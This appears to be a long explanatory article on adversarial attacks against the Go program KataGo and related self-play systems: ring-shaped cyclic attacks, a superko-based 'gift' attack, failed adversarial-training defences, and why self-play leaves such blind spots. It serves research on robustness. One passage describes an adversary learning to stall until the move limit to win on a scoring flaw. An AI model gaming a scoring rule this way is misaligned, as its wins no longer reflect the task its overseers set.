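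These adversaries built rings in different places and put differently shaped groups inside them. A human who can answer one version can answer the others, but the program apparently learned to handle particular shapes rather than the general danger. Search compensated for part of this weakness, since with very few visits the program still often lost to adversaries it had trained against.

The contest also shows that a failed attack is poor evidence that an error has been corrected. The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds won few games against their opponents when those versions of the program used 16 or more visits. These versions looked robust until the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of them even at high visit counts. The original cyclic adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before abruptly finding a strategy that worked.

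Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defence took only 282. This training left the final program about 107 Elo weaker than the original KataGo network in ordinary games, though still superhuman.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might evaluate a group's safety with a local method that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the problem.

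Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch on its own self-play games, keeping KataGo's inputs, outputs and search but replacing the main body of the network with a vision transformer. With 65,536 visits per move, the program won two of three games against professional players. The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against this program, still won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games even when the program used 65,536 visits.

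The 467% in the table overstates the compute used for this attack because it includes training the original adversary against KataGo. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer program.

The transformer had only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper one might do better. They doubt that adding a few layers would help, because the program also lost to the attack on 13-by-13 boards, where it needs to connect information over shorter distances. It even misjudged a ring that they built by hand on an 11-by-11 board.

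They also tested the transformer program throughout its training. It became vulnerable early, and its vulnerability showed no sign of declining as it grew stronger. A small convolutional network trained for comparison followed the same pattern.

Twice during the run, Tseng and colleagues replaced the transformer with a larger, randomly initialized one. The adversaries' win rates dropped each time, then rose quickly while the new network trained on games that the smaller one had played. This suggests that self-play data can pass the weakness from one network to the next.

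However, both adversaries had trained against finished, strong networks, so they may have done badly against early networks because those played in unfamiliar ways. The rising win rates are good evidence that further self-play didn't remove the weakness, but weaker evidence that the underlying value error grew.

### The gift attack

One of the adversaries found a weakness that did not involve rings. Tseng and colleagues trained it against the December 2023 version of KataGo, starting from the same early, non-cyclic adversary to encourage a different strategy.

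The attack uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo cannot capture that stone in return, because doing so would recreate the position from before KataGo added its stone. The adversary sets up the position so that the exchange also brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life.

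KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Offering the two stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule, and a human would not have done it.

The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply as KataGo searched more. This is probably because the adversary punishes the gift quickly. Once the search reaches the capture, the rules forbid the recapture, whatever the network predicts, and searching only a little further reveals the damage. In a cyclic attack, the adversary may need many more moves to fill the ring's liberties, and the network rates the ring as safe in most of the positions along the way.

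The length of the refutation can't be the whole explanation, because some cyclic attacks also fail against deeper search, including that of the separately trained adversary that fell from 81% to 4%. That adversary and the ninth-round adversary both trained against the final program with at most 512 visits, but only the ninth-round attack kept working against much deeper search. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the amount of training and the starting point may matter.

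They also checked whether the gift adversary won only because it searched slightly more than KataGo. With no search, it and two cyclic adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of games against victims using 512 visits.

At one stage of the adversary's training, however, 59% of its games reached the move limit, where the program scored the unfinished board. Tseng and colleagues worried that the adversary was learning to stall in positions that counted as wins only because the game had stopped early. They began treating such games as losses, and later as worse than ordinary losses, until the stalling disappeared. Otherwise, some of the adversary's wins might have reflected a flaw in the scoring instead of a mistake by KataGo.

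### Self-play as the suspected cause

Programs from several developers share the cyclic weakness, so Tseng and colleagues argue that a common feature probably causes it. The transformer experiment makes convolutional networks an unlikely cause, which leaves self-play as a likely candidate. A program that plays only against an equally strong copy that judges positions the same way has little incentive to explore, and it may settle on a method of judging groups that works everywhere except on rings.

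The argument fits the evidence about how the error persists. Most of KataGo's training failed to remove it, the transformer program developed it from its own games, and a small amount of data from outside ordinary self-play was enough to stop a known attack. That last result makes a simple lack of network capacity less likely as the cause, at least for the shapes in the added data.

Self-play is a weaker explanation for why the defences failed. After nine rounds, the program had lost many games to captured rings, and those games had the correct labels, yet slightly different rings still fooled it. This looks like a failure to generalise, which could affect a network however its training games are produced. Tseng and colleagues allow for this elsewhere in the paper, where they attribute the problem to either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally.

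The two explanations are compatible. Self-play may not produce the refutation, and the network may also not generalize a refutation from one ring to another. The 82% of games that remained self-play may also have kept training the program to evaluate unfamiliar rings as safe.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to replace self-play while keeping the network and search the same. Tseng and colleagues proposed two replacements but did not test them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a growing collection of strategies and trains new ones to beat them. DeepNash, which has worked in the board game Stratego, uses a learning rule designed to approach unexploitable play. If a program trained in one of these ways evaluated new rings correctly without starting from attack positions, the case against self-play would be much stronger. If it still misevaluated them, the network's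 failure to generalise would be the more likely cause.

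## What KataGo's long training runs show

KataGo's history is weaker evidence about what self-play corrects, but it covers a much longer period of training. The main training run of 2019 lasted 19 days, and volunteers have since continued the training. The latest networks that Wang and colleagues describe had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days.

Most of this record comes from observations by KataGo's developer, David Wu, and by Go players who studied the program. Except in some two-day test runs, Wu did not train a second copy without each change for comparison, so other causes could explain some of the improvements that followed.

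### Ladders and resignation in ELF OpenGo

The best record of one error over a whole training run comes from ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, which played about 20 million games against itself. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) used it to study ladders, the long capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero also learned late.

In a ladder, the attacker reduces a stone to one liberty. The defender extends the stone to gain a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the chase continues diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender can't gain a second liberty by extending and loses the whole chain. But if one of the defender's stones is already in the path, the chain connects to it and escapes. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore determine whether the ladder works.

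Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions and counted the program's mistakes on them throughout training. The mistakes generally became rarer while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) stayed fixed, but became more common after each cut in the rate, then declined again. Some mistakes remained late in the run, even when the search grew from 1,600 to 6,400 visits. Because the number of mistakes rose and fell, comparing only two networks from this run could have shown either improvement or decline.

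Facebook AI Research (2019) suggests that the program learns ladders by brute force, needing more training for each additional length. Tree search also has trouble with ladders because they require a long series of correct moves. If the search picks each move correctly 90% of the time, it gets 30 in a row right only about 4% of the time.

Self-play still reduced the error, probably because a misread ladder has quick consequences. Each threat leaves the defender little choice, so the players usually play the ladder out, and the game result reflects which player read it correctly. However, the program never learned a rule that covered every ladder.

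The network's design may be part of the reason. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested whether trained networks contained the information needed to judge ladders. It froze each network and trained only a small added output to predict whether the stones would escape. On 166,500 test patterns, a purely convolutional network did poorly, while one with transformer layers did much better.

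ELF OpenGo also had an early value error that resignation could have reinforced. The network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon, and those games entered the training data as White wins. Tian and colleagues prevented a feedback loop by training on equal numbers of Black wins and White wins. This works for an error that consistently favours one colour, but a misjudged ring can belong to either player.

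A tournament among networks from the whole run showed a loss of strength between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps. Self-play ratings had hidden this decline because they compared each network only with the one before it, and by that measure strength appeared to rise fairly steadily.

### What KataGo changed

Wu added a conventional ladder calculation to KataGo, so the network does not have to learn ladders entirely from self-play. The calculation identifies stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, both now and on the previous two turns, and moves that would catch the opponent in one. The network receives these results as part of its input.

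In one of his two-day test runs, Wu removed all the Go-specific inputs, including those for ladders and liberties, along with two shortcuts for ending games. The resulting program was 161 Elo weaker and would have needed about 1.55 times as much training to match KataGo. He did not test the ladder inputs alone, so their share of the benefit is unknown.

Wu also changed the search to give surprising moves a fairer trial. Once a move at the root has received a visit, KataGo makes sure that it receives at least

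$$n_{\text{forced}}=\sqrt{2\,P\,N}$$

visits, where $P$ is the move's prior after the random noise and $N$ is the total number of visits so far. With a prior of 1.1% and 800 visits, the minimum is a little over four. Under the usual formula, the search might abandon the same move after one bad evaluation.

Most moves tried because of exploration noise are bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra visits it forces on them from the policy target unless the move turns out well. Removing both the forced visits and the subtraction lowered its rating by 53 Elo in the two-day test. The test measured playing strength, so the effect on value errors is unclear.

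A few extra visits can reveal a quick refutation, but they are unlikely to reveal a capture that takes dozens of moves. KataGo also forces these visits on only about a quarter of its turns. On the others it makes 100 to 200 visits without noise, which lets it finish more games and collect more value labels. Self-play therefore completes a long refutation only if many shallow searches choose the right moves.

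### A week on one problem

Igo Hatsuyoron is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. In it, large groups race to capture one another, and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. Earlier programs missed many of the key moves, and so did KataGo after its 19-day run.

In 2019 Wu tried training KataGo on the problem itself, and described the experiment on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. He started from the strongest network of the earlier run and trained it for a week on the same 28 GPUs:

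- About 70% of the games started from the problem. The rest were ordinary games, to preserve KataGo's general strength.
- About one in six of the problem games began at the original position. The others began later, in lines from human solutions or lines that KataGo had preferred in the first few days.
- Wu did not tell the program which moves or evaluations people believed were correct.
- The program set White's bonus to the number of points it currently considered fair, with a little random variation.
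- Wu roughly halved the window of stored games, so that new results would replace old ones sooner.

The adjustable bonus made the results more informative. A three-point mistake in one corner doesn't change the winner or the value label if Black is 20 points ahead, but it can change both if the bonus makes the game even.

KataGo changed its preferred line repeatedly during the week. It rediscovered the *guzumi*, a strange-looking move that human analysts had found and believed to be part of the solution, only in the last few days. By the end, it could distinguish positions in which a single liberty decided a major fight.

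It also suggested three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, whereas KataGo's line had White winning by one or two, depending on the scoring rules. Early human analysis seemed to support the new moves but did not prove them correct.

Some errors remained. In a few lines, KataGo's first evaluation differed greatly from its evaluation after it had played the line out. In others, it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

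The experiment is good evidence that missing data had caused much of the misjudgment. Wu changed little in the training method except where the games began, and training then corrected errors that had persisted through millions of ordinary games.

But the starting positions also gave KataGo some help. Those from human solutions could already include moves it would have struggled to find, even though Wu did not label those moves as good. He left open whether starting only from the original position would have worked. He also devoted most of a week's training to one problem, which is impractical for every unusual position in Go.

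### Later errors in the same problem

Other enthusiasts continued the work, and Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) records several more corrections. The 2019 network delayed the guzumi, but the human analysts concluded that Black had to play it earlier. The results from a specially trained 2020 network supported their conclusion.

The analysts also found a line that ended in a triple ko, a repeating cycle of captures that leaves the game without a result. The 2019 network did not avoid it, and the 2020 network could still play into it if Black delayed the guzumi. After more training on that position, the 2021 network played the fight better.

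In mid-2021 one analyst tried a familiar sequence of moves in a different order. About half of a set of KataGo's self-play games from the resulting position contained mistakes, and more search visits did not reliably reduce the mistakes. The network improved greatly after its trainer added those games to the training material, but it still made errors.

These later cases show that a correction can be narrow. The network had trained intensively on the problem but still misplayed lines that the training had barely covered. The problem remains unsettled, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that AlphaZero-like programs have produced no definitive result.

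### Why a ring looks safe

Wu has proposed an explanation for the network's errors on cyclic groups. Because each convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points, the network may count a long chain's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, a stone that receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and adds one liberty of its own passes four to its western neighbour.

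This method works on a straight or branching chain because the total never returns to the same stone. On a closed ring, the total can go around and include the same liberties more than once.

Suppose a ring of 20 stones has two liberties left, and the network passes totals along it for 40 steps. Each total goes round the ring twice, so it counts the two liberties as four. At a stone with no liberty of its own, the totals from both directions add up to eight. The ring is close to capture, but the network's count makes it look much safer. This is a simplified example, since nobody has identified the exact calculation inside KataGo.

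Small rings cause less trouble because a few layers can span them and they are common enough that the network has many chances to learn them.

Wu tested the explanation by editing positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment disappeared in many cases. He also found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another program based on AlphaZero) all badly misjudged rings. He was more than 70% confident that the network's design and a shortage of data were the main reasons for the error.

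Tseng and colleagues later trained a transformer program that also misjudged rings, even though it did not have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. This weakens the part of the explanation about network design. The transformer may have learned a similar shortcut for another reason.

The shortage of data could affect either design. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. He bases this on how rarely they appear in professional play, not on a count of KataGo's games. If he is right, the network would gain little from a better method.

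### Adding rings to self-play

KataGo's developers responded by starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games with large rings already on the board. Within two months, Wu saw dramatic changes in the policy and value predictions for many such positions. The predictions were still improving from one network to the next.

This was a tiny share of training compared with the 70% that Wu had used for Igo Hatsuyoron, but it was enough to start correcting an error that years of ordinary self-play had not corrected. KataGo still played both sides in the added games, so it must have been able to find some refutations once the ring was on the board.

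Some types of ring were harder to learn than others, and new attacks still worked after the old ones had failed. KataGo's developer attributes this to the enormous variety of fights that can involve a ring. The right move can depend on the ring's size, how much space it encloses, whether the group inside is alive, dead or undecided, and whether the ring is also in a capturing race with a group outside.

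Ordinary capturing races vary just as much as those involving rings of stones, but self-play produces them constantly and rarely produces rings. The network doesn't generalize well enough from other races to handle the ones with rings.

Suppose six features of a ring each have three possible forms, giving 729 combinations. If 0.3% of a million games start from rings, that is 3,000 games, an average of about four per combination. The network can learn the common combinations and still misjudge many others. An adversary needs only one combination that works, and has little reason to look for more after finding it.

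### A rule that almost never matters

The gift error has a different explanation. KataGo offers two stones because it does not account for the superko rule, which will stop it from recapturing. This rule almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes occur in ordinary games where a different move order makes the offer harmless.

KataGo's developer tested the network by switching between versions of the superko rule in these positions. Its predictions stayed the same, although the change should have affected who was winning. His best guess is that the network had learned the shape was safe and applied this to the rare case where it was not.

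This is mainly an approximation error, since learning the exception would improve very few predictions.

### Searching the moves KataGo rejects

The KataGo project has also looked for errors on small boards by building opening books, which are large collections of analysed positions. When the program returns to a position in the book, it treats the moves already recorded there as illegal, so the search has to explore alternatives that KataGo would normally neglect.

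The results depend strongly on board size. On 7-by-7 boards, the evaluations of the main lines hardly changed even as the book grew fiftyfold. The corrected blind spots were in side lines that did not affect the overall result.

On 8-by-8 boards, the book changed several important evaluations. In some cases, lines that had looked drawn after millions of visits turned out to be lost. Extra search had evidently failed to find the refutations while it kept favouring the same moves.

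The normal KataGo network was not accurate enough for many important lines on 9-by-9 boards. In 2023 the project spent about three months training a network for that board size on a few powerful home GPUs. The new network was far stronger on 9-by-9 boards and handled most of those lines better. Training on more 9-by-9 games helped, although smaller boards also make games shorter and allow a deeper search.

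Errors remained even with the specialised network. In February 2026 the project made the 9-by-9 books about 70% larger and found further blind spots. Some lines changed from draws to wins or losses, and others from wins or losses to draws. The new evaluations are probably better, but they still come from KataGo's own search, so they are not proofs.

### The match against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he received a two-stone handicap. Before the final game, analysis gave him a 99% chance of winning and a lead of about 18.5 points.

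KataGo therefore began at a large disadvantage and could lose without misjudging any position. In the second game, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, Shin correctly followed an opening sequence of more than 50 moves and later split a large White group. Neither account attributes his wins to a position that KataGo misjudged, so the match is not clear evidence of a locked-in error.
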